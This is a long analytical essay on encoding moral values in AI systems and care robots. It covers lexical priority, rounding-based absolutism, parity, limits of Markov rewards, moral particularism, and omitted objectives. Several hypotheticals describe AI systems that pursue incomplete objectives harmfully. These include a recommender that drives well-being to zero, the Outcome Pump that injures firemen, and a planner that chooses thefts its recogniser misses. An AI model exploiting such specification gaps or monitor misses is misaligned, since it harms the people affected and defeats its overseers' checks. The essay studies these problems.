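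A single ranking also has to keep two acts in the same order when other options are added, but ordinary moral judgments sometimes change that order. Suppose a passer-by can rescue a child from a collapsing building only by losing both arms. Most people would say that he may either do so or stay outside. If an act is permissible only when no available act ranks higher, the two must rank equally. Now suppose there are two children, and he would lose both arms whether he saved one or both. Many people would say that he may still stay outside, but that it would be wrong to go in and save only one. Staying outside must then rank above saving one, although the two ranked equally in the first case. The designer can add an entry for leaving behind a child who could have been rescued without further sacrifice, but the value of saving one child then depends on what else the rescuer could have done.

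Philosophers still disagree about whether every plausible moral theory can be consequentialized, or rewritten as a consequentialist theory that gives the same verdicts. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* lists Dreier, Peterson and Portmore among those who think so, and cites Brown on the other side. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) goes further than Brown and argues that the strategy fails even for Aristotelian virtue ethics and Kantian ethics. Much depends on what counts as part of an outcome. Even if the strategy always worked, it would help a designer less than it appears to, because to write a table that matches Kant's theory, she would first have to know the theory's verdict on every case the table covers.

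### A million and one pinches

Dreier's method represents an absolute ban as a penalty with lexical priority, meaning that no amount of anything else can outweigh it. An ordinary number can't represent such a penalty. If a death counts as 1,000,000 units of harm and a pinch counts as 1, then a million pinches are exactly as bad as a death, and a million and one are worse. Giving death a larger weight only raises the number of pinches needed to equal it.

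If the robot could never cause more than 1,000 pinches, though, a weight of 1,000,000, or even 1,001, leads to the same decisions as an absolute rule whenever the outcomes are certain. Similarly, converting clock times to minutes never puts 2:59 after 3:00, because the minutes stop at 59 and an hour is worth 60. A designer who knows the limits of her robot's job can often use a large enough number as a ban, but she has to recalculate it if the robot takes on a bigger job.

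Even without a limit, a single number is enough if the designer doesn't give every pinch the same weight. She can score p pinches as p / (p + 1). The first pinch then counts 1/2, the second adds 1/6, and no number of pinches reaches 1, which is the weight of a death. This scale ranks every combination of deaths and pinches as the absolute rule does. It would be bad for weighing gambles, because it adds almost nothing for the ten-thousandth pinch.

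One number is not enough when the more important quantity can take any value in a range, as a chance of death can. The economist Gérard Debreu proved this in the 1950s. Suppose each option combines a chance of death between 0 and 1 with either a pinch or no pinch. A lower chance of death is always better, and the pinch only breaks ties. If a formula scored every option by this rule, then for each chance of death, the option without the pinch would score higher than the option with it, leaving a gap between the two scores. Every gap contains a fraction, such as 1/2 or 17/40, so each chance of death could be matched with a fraction from its gap. No two chances would share a fraction, because both options with the lower chance of death would score above both options with the higher one, so their gaps couldn't overlap. But mathematicians can arrange all the fractions in one endless list, and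 Georg Cantor showed in the nineteenth century that no list can include every number between 0 and 1. There are therefore too few fractions to match every chance of death, so no such formula can exist, however complicated.

The proof limits what a single number can represent, but a program can store two numbers and compare them in order, as MARS does with its layers. Shakerinava and colleagues cite a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner that covers the general case. If someone's preferences meet every von Neumann–Morgenstern condition except continuity, a list of numbers compared from first to last will represent them. Because a computer rounds its probabilities, one huge number could technically still work in a program, but two numbers are less likely to fail when somebody changes the rounding.

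### Any chance at all

An absolute ban violates continuity. No pinch is better than a pinch, and a pinch is better than a death, so continuity requires that some chance of death be exactly as bad as a pinch. With the weights above, that chance is one in a million. The finite scheme therefore allows any chance of death below 0.001 to spare people 1,000 pinches, while strict lexical priority rules out every chance. Shakerinava and colleagues' version of this strict rule is an axiom called "Safety First", under which any gamble with any chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than every safe one.

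Strict lexical priority would make a robot useless in most jobs. Suppose it can fetch a patient's painkillers by a main road, with a 0.0000013 chance of killing somebody, or by back lanes, with a chance of 0.0000012. It must take the lanes, even if the trip takes all day and the patient is in pain throughout. Real estimates of risk almost never tie, so the lower-priority number almost never affects the choice. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexical objectives suit only goals that nobody should trade off, and that such cases may be less common in practice. They also compare lexical priority with a cap on risk, where the program looks for the best path whose risk stays below a set level. A cap is far more usable, but the designer has to choose the level.

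Sensible people also accept small risks of killing someone for minor benefits, as they do when they drive to the shops, and a defender of finite weights can point to this. But small risks add up. Suppose the robot accepts a 0.0009 chance of killing someone to spare 1,000 pinches, and does this 1,000 times with independent risks. It spares a million pinches, and the chance that it kills at least one person is about 59%. By the robot's weights, the expected benefit outweighs the expected harm. Anyone who would refuse to kill one person outright to spare a million pinches should be uneasy about a robot that does nearly the same thing through many small risks.

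### A conscience with levels

Sweeney ran into this problem with his ethics calculator. He noticed that with finite weights it could recommend torturing one person to create enough happy people, which his conscience rejected. His later conscience calculator puts wrongs on two main levels. Lying, stealing, wasting resources and killing an animal are on level 0. Murder, torture, child abuse and causing human extinction are on level 1. Level 1 has lexical priority, so it would be better to lie for the rest of one's life than to murder one person. Very minor failures go on a third level that hardly counts. The AI takes an option with no conscience weight if it can find one, and otherwise the option with the least.

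Within level 1, the calculator still uses ordinary numbers. Sweeney keeps his earlier calculator's equation for the right to life, but now treats the result as the weight on the AI's conscience if it violates that right. Letting a typical person die counts as 1. Killing an innocent person who is barely in harm's way (h = 0.001) counts as about 91,000, so the AI would kill her to save 100,000 people. The levels therefore keep theft and lies from outweighing a life, but a large enough number of other lives still can.

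Sweeney also lowers the weight for people who are to blame for the danger. A badly distracted driver who is about to run over pedestrians gets a weight of at most about 3, and a villain who planned the killing gets at most 0.001. An AI that could steer the distracted driver's car into a barrier would not do so to protect one pedestrian, but would to protect four. If the AI can't tell whether a driver is distracted or has just decided to kill, and thinks each equally likely, it averages 3 and 0.01 to get about 1.5.

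The levels need a boundary, but pain comes in degrees. Sweeney proposes making the boundary diffuse by dividing the weight of a pain between the two levels according to his confidence that it is severe enough for the higher one. He might be only 1% confident about an hour of pain rated 4 on a pain scale, 55% confident about an hour at 5 and 99% confident about an hour at 6. For the hour at 5, 55% of the weight would go to the higher level and 45% to the lower one.

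Blurring the boundary doesn't help with comparisons across it. Let the hour at 4 have a total weight of 10, with 0.1 on the higher level and 9.9 on the lower. Suppose the AI can avoid causing that hour of pain only by stealing from a million people, with no worse effects. The theft may weigh millions on the lower level but weighs nothing on the higher one. The AI compares the higher level first, finds 0.1 against 0, and steals from a million people to prevent an hour of pain that Sweeney is 99% sure belongs on the same level as theft. A 0.001% share would have had the same effect. The sharp boundary has only moved down to the mildest pain with any share on the higher level. Blurring does help when comparing two wrongs on the higher level, where the hour at 4 counts for very little beside a real case of torture.

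Sweeney could ignore shares below, say, 5%, but that would bring back a sharp line at 5%. Every lexical scheme has such a line somewhere, though its designer can choose where. Imagine a hundred pains running from torture down to a pinch, each slightly milder than the one before. If enough cases of each pain are worse than one case of the next more severe pain, then enough pinches are worse than torture, because the numbers multiply along the chain. Anyone who denies that enough pinches are worse than torture, and who ranks the pains completely and consistently, must draw a line somewhere on the list, where no number of cases of one pain is worse than a single case of the slightly more severe one.

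Risk causes a similar problem. Sweeney puts a minor risk to someone's life on level 0 and a major risk on level 1. This lets people drive, but taken literally, it also means that exposing ten million people to a one in 100,000 chance of death, which would kill about a hundred of them, is less bad than putting one person in grave danger. The AI would have to add up the risks before assigning a level, as Sweeney does when a villain endangers many people at once.

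### Rounding the risk away

In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) tries to keep an absolute ban without forbidding acts such as driving, which carry a small risk of violating it. His agents give each act two scores, one for how far it can be expected to violate a duty and one for its ordinary value. They round the first score to the nearest multiple of a chosen number and compare acts on the result. They compare ordinary value only if the rounded scores tie.

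Suppose a killing scores −1 and the agent rounds to the nearest 0.1. These figures are invented, since Barrington lets the step depend on the context. A 0.01 chance of killing someone rounds to zero, so a good enough reason can justify it. A 0.2 chance stays at −0.2, and no amount of value can justify it if a safe alternative exists. The method rounds the expected harm, not the probability, so a 0.01 chance of killing a thousand people scores −10 and remains forbidden. The method also works when every option is dangerous. If one option carries a 0.31 chance of killing someone and another a 0.32 chance, both scores round to −0.3, and the agent may take the slightly greater risk if it would also cure a billion headaches. If the chances were 0.34 and 0.36, the scores would round to −0.3 and −0.4, and curing the headaches could not justify the greater risk. The designer therefore still has to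 decide where the cutoff falls.

Barrington's agents also break a principle that looks hard to deny. If you should do something when a certain fact is true, and should also do it when the fact is false, then you should do it even if you don't know which. In Barrington's example, Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber. The revolver has 100 chambers and one bullet.

| | The bullet is in the chamber that fires | The bullet is elsewhere |
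|---|---|---|
| Ronnie pulls the trigger | Amber dies | Amber gets a fright |
| Ronnie doesn't pull | Many other people die | Nothing happens |

Ronnie has a duty not to kill and no duty to save lives. If he knew the bullet was in line, he would have to hold back, because pulling the trigger would certainly kill Amber. If he knew it was elsewhere, he would have no reason to frighten her. But he doesn't know where it is, and his 0.01 chance of killing her rounds to zero. The many lives are then the deciding factor, so he should pull the trigger.

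Barrington thinks an absolutist can accept this. Ronnie is uncertain enough that his duty doesn't bind him, and the lives he might save still count. That is a fair description of the view, but the view gives Ronnie a reason not to check the cylinder first. If he checked, he wouldn't fire no matter what he found, and by his own scoring he expects a better outcome if he fires without looking. Designers generally want a robot to check before it acts, so they would have to add that as a separate duty.

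Because Barrington's agents violate independence as well as continuity, neither a single scale nor Hausner's lists can represent them as maximizing an average. He sees no great loss in this and argues that an absolute ban would be a useful safeguard even if absolutism is false as a moral theory. An AI that concludes it ought to kill millions of innocent people is much more likely to have the wrong goals than to have found a case where killing them is right, so its makers should expect a well-drafted ban to improve its behaviour. This is a good argument for a few bans on enormous harms, but it gives much less support to a ban on lying, since an AI that decides to lie is quite often right.

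Barrington also discusses the robot that kills through a series of small risks. One act that is certain to kill is forbidden, so a hundred acts that each have a 1% chance of killing shouldn't all be permissible. He suggests rounding more finely once the agent has taken some risks. The robot would then need to keep a record of what it has done, because an act that was allowed earlier could later be forbidden.

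### Neither better, worse nor equal

Every scheme so far, except for a few duties left unranked, assumes that any two options can be ranked. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that some options are neither better than, worse than, nor equal to each other. Suppose someone compares a cup of coffee with a cup of jasmine tea and judges that neither tastes better. If the two were equally good, a slightly more fragrant cup of the tea that tasted better than the first would also have to taste better than the coffee. But she may reasonably deny that it does. In that case, none of the three relations holds between the coffee and the original tea. Chang says that they are on a par, which she treats as a fourth way for two things to compare.

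No single scale can reproduce these judgements. Either two numbers are equal or one is larger, and if they are equal, even a tiny increase in one makes it larger.

Some philosophers reply that one drink is better but the drinker can't tell which, or that "better" is vague in the way "bald" is. The first reply is hard to believe about taste, since it isn't clear what fact she could be missing. It is more plausible about careers or medical treatments. The vagueness reply is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't justify using a single scale, because a scale ranks the drinks definitely even when it's vague which one is better.

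The problem could easily arise for a care robot. Suppose one exercise plan will keep a patient walking but hurts, and another will leave her comfortable but less mobile. Her doctors think neither is better. If the robot's table records this as a tie, adding ten seconds of walking a day to the painful plan would make the robot choose it, which the doctors would think absurd.

Several scales can represent some moral choices better than one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory that ranks acts once by how good they are for everyone and once by how good they are for everyone except the agent. An act is permissible unless some alternative ranks higher on both. Suppose you have one aspirin and a severe headache, and a stranger has a mild one. Taking the aspirin yourself is better overall, and giving it away is better for others, so you may do either. If the stranger's headache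 gets slightly worse, you may still do either, whereas a single scale that had scored the two acts equally would now favor giving the aspirin away.

The robot must still choose a plan, perhaps by asking the patient. If it chooses arbitrarily, it might replace the improved painful plan with the comfortable one, since neither is better, and later replace the comfortable plan with the original painful one for the same reason. The patient would then have a worse plan than the one she started with. Barrington points out that agents with gaps in their rankings may do this but don't have to. The robot could avoid it by remembering which plans it has given up and never accepting one that is worse than any of them.

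### Rules about patterns of conduct

The standard kind of reward function is Markov, meaning that the number it gives depends only on the present situation and action, not on what happened earlier. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines which tasks a designer can express with such a function. One way it defines a task is as a set of acceptable policies, where a policy specifies what to do in every situation. The reward function expresses the task if every acceptable policy receives more total reward than every unacceptable one. A stricter version also requires all acceptable policies to receive the same total reward.

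"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" proves that for some tasks, no reward function ranks every acceptable policy above all the others. Its simplest example is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction. The four acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. A function that rewards moving left in one square and up in another also rewards a policy that mixes the two, so it can't rank the policies that stick to one direction above the mixture.

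Suppose that every day the robot visits the two patients who share a room. It may use first names or surnames, as long as it treats both patients alike. A Markov reward gives one number for each way of addressing each patient, so there are four numbers.

| | Patient B by first name | Patient B by surname |
|---|---|---|
| **Patient A by first name** | acceptable | unacceptable |
| **Patient A by surname** | unacceptable | acceptable |

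Each policy's total is one of A's numbers plus one of B's. The totals of the two acceptable policies add up to the sum of all four numbers, and so do the totals of the two unacceptable policies. The acceptable policies therefore can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones. This is the same problem as in the biscuit example, and Abel and colleagues give an equivalent example with two abstract states.

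Such tasks aren't rare. Abel and colleagues wrote a fast algorithm that takes a task and a finite environment, and either finds a suitable reward function or determines that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward function. This happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Random sets may not resemble what a designer would want, so the exact proportions mean little. But many ethical rules, such as driving on one side of the road or treating like cases alike, allow several very different policies and forbid mixing them.

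The designer can fix the naming problem by including how the robot addressed the first patient in its description of the situation. The reward can then penalize addressing the second patient differently. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a systematic way to do this. A reward machine is a small automaton that tracks events and stores just enough about them to turn a reward that depends on the past into one that depends only on the present. In a mining game, for example, it records whether the agent has collected gold or platinum and later gives a reward of 1 or 1.1. But someone has to know which parts of the past matter, because tracking even ten yes-or-no facts about earlier conduct multiplies the number of situations by 1,024.

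Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, summarize a 2023 result by Michael Bowling and colleagues. A Markov reward can represent someone's preferences among policies if and only if those preferences meet the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. Roughly, the fifth condition requires that delaying a choice between two futures by one step reduces the choice's importance by a set factor but never reverses the preference, whatever happens in that step.

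Promises violate this condition. If nothing has been promised, the robot should spend Tuesday afternoon charging its battery rather than sitting with a patient who is asleep. If it promised on Monday to be there when she woke up, it should sit with her. What happened on Monday reverses which of the two ways of spending Tuesday is better. A reward function based only on Tuesday can't express this unless the robot's description of Tuesday includes the promise.

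In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that, for a goal with several parts, one Markov reward can replace several only when the combined goal is a weighted sum of them. That rules out lexical priority, except in trivial cases, as well as making the worst-off part as good as possible and maximizing one thing once another has passed a threshold. Their result requires the single reward to rank every policy correctly, including the bad ones. A designer who wants only to make one particular policy come out best can always do so if that policy picks one definite action in each situation, by giving 1 for that action and 0 for anything else. But she would already have to know the right action in every situation. Skalse and Abate think the full ranking matters in practice, because training rarely finds the best policy and the designer will care which of the others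 she gets.

Skalse and Abate found a further limit in goals about what remains possible, such as the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to where it started. The agent doesn't have to go back, so nothing it does shows whether it has obeyed. A hospital might want a robot never to leave a patient without a way to call for help, even if the patient never needs to call. A designer who knows the ward's layout can list every position in which a parked robot would block the call button and penalize each one, but the list may be wrong if the hospital moves the beds. Skalse and Abate proved that a reward function can always match such a goal in one known environment, but that none can match it in all environments unless the goal is trivial.

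Other ways of writing down a goal can express some of these rules. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares what 17 of them can express. One is temporal logic, which lets a designer write "always" and "never" directly. Abel and colleagues found that even when an ordinary reward function can express a task in each of several environments, such as different wards, there may be no single reward function that works in all of them.

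## Unforeseen cases and the step from the world to the numbers

A designer who can use several scales, ranked layers and a record of past promises can write down almost any moral view she can state, but stating it may be harder. The playwright Jean Kerr prepared for a dinner party by telling her three young sons not to go in the living room, use the guest towels or leave their bicycles on the front steps. They ate the daisies on the dining-room table, which she hadn't thought to forbid. Seo and Thorson use the story in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs* to illustrate how often people meet situations unlike any they have faced before. A better notation wouldn't have helped Kerr foresee that the boys would eat the daisies.

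Several philosophers and AI researchers have argued that no list of rules or values will cover everything that matters. They were working on different problems, and a designer can accept some of their premises while rejecting others.

### Why the list might never be complete

In 1930 the British philosopher W. D. Ross argued that people have several basic, or prima facie, duties, such as keeping promises and not injuring anyone, and that no fixed ranking settles conflicts between them. A promise to meet a friend for lunch outweighs doing a stranger a small favour, but it doesn't outweigh helping a stranger who is bleeding in the road. Generalists think that people can best understand morality through principles, and particularists deny it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* describes Ross as a generalist about prima facie duties but apparently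 a particularist about what a person should do overall.

On Ross's view, a designer could list the duties but not finish assigning their weights. His examples of conflicting duties don't rule out weights, though, because a program that valued the promise at 2 and graded the stranger's need from 0 to 5 would handle both strangers correctly. Ross could reply that somebody still has to judge how great the need is and how much this particular promise matters, and that the numbers only record those judgements.

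John McDowell went further in a 1979 article, "Virtue and Reason". He thought a kind person sees what a situation calls for. If someone wrote her outlook down as a set of rules, a case would eventually turn up in which applying them mechanically struck her as wrong, even though she hadn't changed her mind about anything. To argue that people can be consistently kind without following a formula, even unconsciously, McDowell used Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that even continuing the series 2, 4, 6, 8 depends on people sharing a sense of what counts as going on in the same way. But computers continue that series without difficulty, so the argument gives no reason to think that kindness is harder to program than addition. It shows at most that a consistent practice need not rest on a formula. McDowell's main reason for claiming that kindness has no formula was that it seems implausible that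 any adult's moral outlook would fit into one.

Jonathan Dancy, the leading particularist, argues that a feature that favours an act in one situation may count for nothing in another, or may even be "a reason on the other side" (quoted in PhilPapers' *moral particularism*). If you borrow a book from a friend, that is normally a reason to return it to him. But if you then learn that he stole it from the library, Dancy thinks you have no reason to return it to him. Similarly, a patient's enjoyment usually counts in favour of what a care robot is doing, but if she is enjoying a joke at her room-mate's expense, her enjoyment may make the joke worse.

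As with the biscuits, a program that adds up one number per feature can't represent this. A table with a separate row for every combination of features could represent it, but would need 1,048,576 rows for twenty yes-or-no features.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a related point about how many things people value. *Value is Complex and Fragile*, which draws on his essays, describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump that raises the probability of whatever its user asks for. The user's mother is inside a burning building, and he asks the device to get her out. The gas main explodes and throws her body out of the building. He rewinds time and asks again, ruling out explosions, and she falls from a window and breaks her neck. After a dozen more attempts, he specifies that she must be sitting unharmed in the chair beside him within ten minutes. The device achieves this, but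 twelve of the thirteen firemen who went in die or suffer crippling injuries.

The user had no statement about firemen in mind, but he recognised that the outcome was bad when he saw it. Yudkowsky also thinks that leaving out one value can ruin all the others. For example, a mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might replay a single ideal experience for ever. *Value is Complex and Fragile* grants, however, that a brain is finite, so some finite set of statements would describe how its owner judges. One reader of Sweeney's posts guessed that a decent ethics calculator would take up terabytes. The argument therefore supports the claim that nobody could write the full list by hand, but not the stronger claim that no such list exists.

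Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, adds that people are bad at reporting their own values. He describes experiments in which men looked at photographs of two women's faces and said which they preferred. The researchers sometimes secretly handed a man the photograph he had not chosen, and many happily explained why they had chosen it. Hibbard compares writing down values to writing rules for machine translation. Expert linguists wrote such rules, but language has too many special cases, and programs that learned statistically from large samples of human language did better. He concludes that AI systems should learn human values the same way.

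The history of translation is good evidence that learned rules can beat hand-written ones where exceptions are common. The photographs fit Hibbard's argument less well, because the men who defended the wrong face had also failed to notice that it was the wrong one. If verdicts are that unstable, a program that learns from them has a problem too. Hibbard hopes that averaging over many people will filter out the inconsistencies, which should work for random errors but not for errors that most people share.

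### Writing the exceptions in

Generalists reply that a principle can include its exceptions. Väyrynen, in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism*, notes that people commonly accept that a principle against hurting others must be refined to allow self-defence, and still think that some similar principle is correct. Dancy's example of the borrowed book can be handled the same way, with a rule that you should return what you borrow to the lender unless he stole it. That rule is general, even though having borrowed something is a reason to return it in one case and not in the other. Dancy therefore has to show that no list of exceptions could be complete, as well as that reasons change from case to case. The exceptions may well have exceptions of their own, since perhaps you should return the book to the thief if he is on his way to the library to give it back.

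The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* reports that one of particularists' chief motives is that brilliant philosophers have searched for true moral principles throughout history without finding any that are widely accepted. This is some evidence for particularism, but disagreement between Kantians and utilitarians doesn't show that both are wrong.

Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, objects that Dancy's examples don't involve ultimate reasons. Borrowing may matter only because the lender has a right to the book. A lender who stole the book has no such right, so if the table lists the right instead of the borrowing, the exception disappears. Crisp also thinks some features never change direction. For example, causing an animal to suffer seems always to count against an act. If he is right, a designer can shorten her table by choosing more basic features.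 But a robot can detect that someone handed over a book much more easily than that he had a right to it.

Particularists don't treat all features alike either. If anything could matter in a suitable context, cruelty and the colour of someone's shoelaces would seem equally relevant to morality. Some particularists therefore call cruelty a default reason, meaning one that counts unless something in the context stops it from counting. *Turning on Default Reasons* argues that most ways of distinguishing default reasons from others are implausible or don't solve the problem. The idea would still be familiar to a programmer, who would probably write the table as defaults with lists of exceptions anyway.

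The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* suggests that the strongest defensible version of particularism allows some moral principles but considers them "at best crutches" that a morally sensitive person would not need. A robot isn't a morally sensitive person, so it may need them. In *Principled Ethics*, Ridge and McKeever (2006) defend what they call generalism as a regulative ideal, which is roughly the view that people should keep looking for principles that cover the cases, whether or not they ever finish. A conscientious designer would keep working on her table in much the same way.

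Engineers have a simpler reply: they don't need to codify morality to build a robot for one job. A robot that can only carry pills and press a call button may one day be in a burning building, but it can't send thirteen firemen inside. Its designer can also have it stop and call a nurse whenever a situation falls outside the table. This reply is sensible and answers most of Yudkowsky's examples. But the instruction to stop and call a nurse works only if the program detects such situations, and a robot with Kerr's three rules would have classified the daisies as an ordinary case in which nothing was forbidden.

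### What happens to whatever the objective leaves out

The harm from an omission also depends on how hard the system pursues the objectives it was given. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that one of the most common patterns in badly specified objectives is that they leave out something people care about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove conditions under which such an omission leads to disaster.

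In their example, a company that runs a content recommendation service cares about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four scores. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. The company can measure revenue easily and engagement at some expense, so it tells the program to maximize the sum of those two. Suppose the service starts with low revenue and engagement and high diversity and well-being. These starting figures are invented, and the rest follows from the formula.

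| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Program's objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The program's objective rises in every row. The true value also rises at first, because the service had been neglecting revenue and engagement, but it peaks at 20 and ends lower than it began. The final step raises the objective by only 0.1 and uses up all the remaining diversity and well-being. If the company had reviewed the program after three rows, it would have concluded that it had chosen a good objective.

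Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if such a system settles into a final state, everything the objective omits will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the system could still trade some of it for more of what the objective includes. This need not be catastrophic, since the lowest level in the table is 0 and the true value therefore never falls below 14.1.

Their main theorem covers omitted scores that can fall much further. Suppose that only revenue and well-being matter, that their sum can be at most 10, and that either can go below zero. People count each point below zero twice. With revenue at 10 and well-being at 0, the true value is 10. With revenue at 30 and well-being at −20, it is 30 − 40 = −10. With revenue at 1,010 and well-being at −1,000, it is −990, and it keeps falling as long as well-being can keep falling. If people counted points below zero only once, the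 true value would be 10 in all three cases, and omitting well-being would do no harm.

The difference between those two versions is the theorem's central condition. Loosely, it requires that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or bad. When this holds, pursuing any fixed objective that leaves out something people value will eventually push the true value below any given level, provided an omitted score can fall far enough. If the condition fails, a system could pursue at least one incomplete objective forever without that result. The theorem also assumes that people always want more of each thing, that the things compete for limited resources, and that the system keeps pursuing its objective as far as it can.

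This last assumption matters a great deal for hand-assigned values. A robot that compares two rows of a medicine table picks one of two actions and stops, so the missing row for vitamins leads it to override one refusal at a time. A planner that searches millions of possible actions for the highest total is much closer to what the theorem describes. A narrow job also limits how far the omitted scores can fall, since a robot that carries pills can do less damage than a program that runs a hospital's budget.

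Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to stop the system from changing anything that isn't in the objective. In the table, diversity and well-being would stay at 7 each. Their squares use 98 of the 100, so revenue and engagement could not rise above 1, and the program would do no harm and no good. With spare resources it could do some good, but the designer would still have to keep it from changing many things she hasn't identified.

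The other remedy is to keep changing the objective to whatever currently matters most for the resources it uses. At the start, that is revenue and engagement. Once all four scores reach 5, they matter equally, and the company can switch the program off at the best possible point. This result is guaranteed only if the program doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can respond, and if the company remains free to change the objective. The company must also notice that well-being is falling, even though it left well-being out of the objective because it was so hard to measure.

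A corrected objective can still leave something out. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) describes a hypothetical financial AI whose makers have already updated its objective. It now maximizes the probability that a client will have a comfortable minimum of wealth at retirement. One client is rich on paper when she retires but can't reliably pay for anything.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion about any fixed objective that scores outcomes, whether someone writes it by hand or a program learns it from data. They measure how much information about the designer's wishes an objective must contain if a highly capable agent is to pursue it safely:

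information needed ≥ D / p

Here p is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might be in. D grows as the results of pursuing an arbitrary objective get worse relative to the safety threshold. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes. Any given outcome is probably unattainable, so the designer might have to specify millions or billions of alternatives.

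The bound depends heavily on such guesses. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 on a scale where 1 is best, an arbitrary objective scores about 0.001, and p is one in a billion. The bound is then about four billion bits, or half a gigabyte, and AI companies train on far more data than that. Half a gigabyte might still be much too little, because the formula gives only a minimum. Marklund and colleagues also assume that knowing the value of one outcome tells us nothing about the value of another, except in a version where outcomes fall into known groups of equal value. They argue that such groups would help little. But learning from examples works by using similarities between cases, and they leave most of the analysis of those similarities for future work.

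Their theorem doesn't cover objectives that evaluate actions directly, so it doesn't apply to removing overriding from the robot's list of options. But the designer still has to think of the actions to remove, and whatever goal the robot pursues with its remaining options may also be incomplete.

### Something has to recognise the theft

Even if a complete table gives theft a value of −1,000, the number has no effect until some part of the system classifies an action as theft. Seo and Thorson discuss a rule against taking things from a shop without paying. To follow it, a person or a machine must first recognise that it is in a shop, and inferring this from what it sees may take many further rules. Humans do this without noticing. Philosophers who believe in principles face the same problem. O'Neill (1998), in *Universalism and particularism*, reports that some of them describe judgement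 as the skill of identifying which acts fall under which principles. She adds that universalists and particularists have both found it difficult to explain how judgement works.

The care robot might take a confused patient's car keys from her bedside table. A camera would show only a robot picking up some keys. The same act would be theft if a stranger did it, but it might be a sensible precaution if the patient's daughter had asked for it, depending on whether the daughter is entitled to decide and whether the patient will get the keys back.

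Sweeney proposes having a weaker AI do the recognition. The main AI thinks of ways to do what its user wants, such as making money. The weaker one identifies which wrongs on his list each plan would involve and estimates the figures for his formulas, such as people's ages and how much pain they would feel. The calculator then works out the conscience weights and approves or vetoes each plan. A critic had asked, in effect, why an AI clever enough to apply the list couldn't simply do what a wise version of its user would want. Sweeney replied that the weaker AI wouldn't need to understand anything so broad.

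The critic pointed out that the list includes failing to hold someone accountable for a wrong and failing to help a stranger avoid major emotional pain. To detect the second, an AI would have to work out a plan's effects on people all over the world. Sweeney's proposal looks reasonable for detecting acts such as killing someone or carrying unpaid goods out of a shop, but entries like these two require nearly as much understanding as the instruction Sweeney wanted to avoid.

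A stronger objection came up in an online discussion about law. Somebody had proposed that an AI should take only actions with a probability below 0.0001 of breaking any law. A machine-learning researcher replied that nobody can write a clear definition of lawbreaking into a program. Developers could train a system to recognise lawbreaking, the researcher said, but then they might as well train it to recognise what they want it to do, which would be more useful. A lawyer answered that law is more definite than human values because it has authoritative texts and courts to settle disputes. The researcher thought that an AI able to interpret those texts could also understand ordinary requests.

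The researcher is right that a programmed value for theft doesn't remove the need for training. But his reply leaves out that people can audit a separate recogniser. If the robot takes a visitor's umbrella and the recogniser didn't classify this as theft, the engineers know that recognition failed and can train it on more umbrellas. If the recogniser did classify it as theft, the penalty was too small, and the designer can raise it. With a single network trained to approve or reject actions, the engineers could see only that it approved this one. A separate recogniser also lets people settle one question at a time. For example, nurses who disagree about when to override a refusal can usually agree on whether the patient refused.

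The audit may make the recogniser look safer than it is. Suppose the recogniser misses 5% of thefts at random, and a planner trying to make money considers twenty thefts, each more profitable than any honest option. The chance that the recogniser misses at least one is 64%, and because a missed theft carries no penalty, the planner will choose it. Sweeney distrusts trained ethical systems even when their accuracy is above 90%, so he shouldn't trust a recogniser that catches 95% of thefts to supply the inputs to his calculator.

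Labels such as "theft" can also include a moral judgement. If the people who label the examples call it theft when the robot takes the keys for a bad reason and safekeeping when it takes them for a good one, the recogniser has already learned the moral decision and the −1,000 only repeats it. It would be better for the recogniser to output plainer facts, such as who owns the keys, who asked for them and whether they were returned, and for the table to assign values to those. But the table would then need a row for each combination of facts, which would make it long again.

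### Values that go out of date

In the 1950s many American doctors thought it kinder not to tell patients they had cancer. Suppose a hospital at the time had used a care robot whose table gave −5 for frightening a patient and −1 for withholding a diagnosis. The robot would have kept the news from patients, and it would still be doing so if nobody had changed the table. Hibbard asks whether we would want our world run according to the prejudices of past centuries, and argues that an AI must update its values as people change theirs. Values learned from examples have the same problem, because a network trained on the verdicts of 1950s doctors would go on hiding diagnoses until somebody retrained it.

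The same rigidity is useful when someone wants to change the robot's values for bad reasons. A son who doesn't want his mother to know how ill she is could ask a robot every day for a month to hide it from her. If the robot had a modern table, its weights would be the same at the end of the month. A robot that kept learning from the people around it might have picked up his preference by then.

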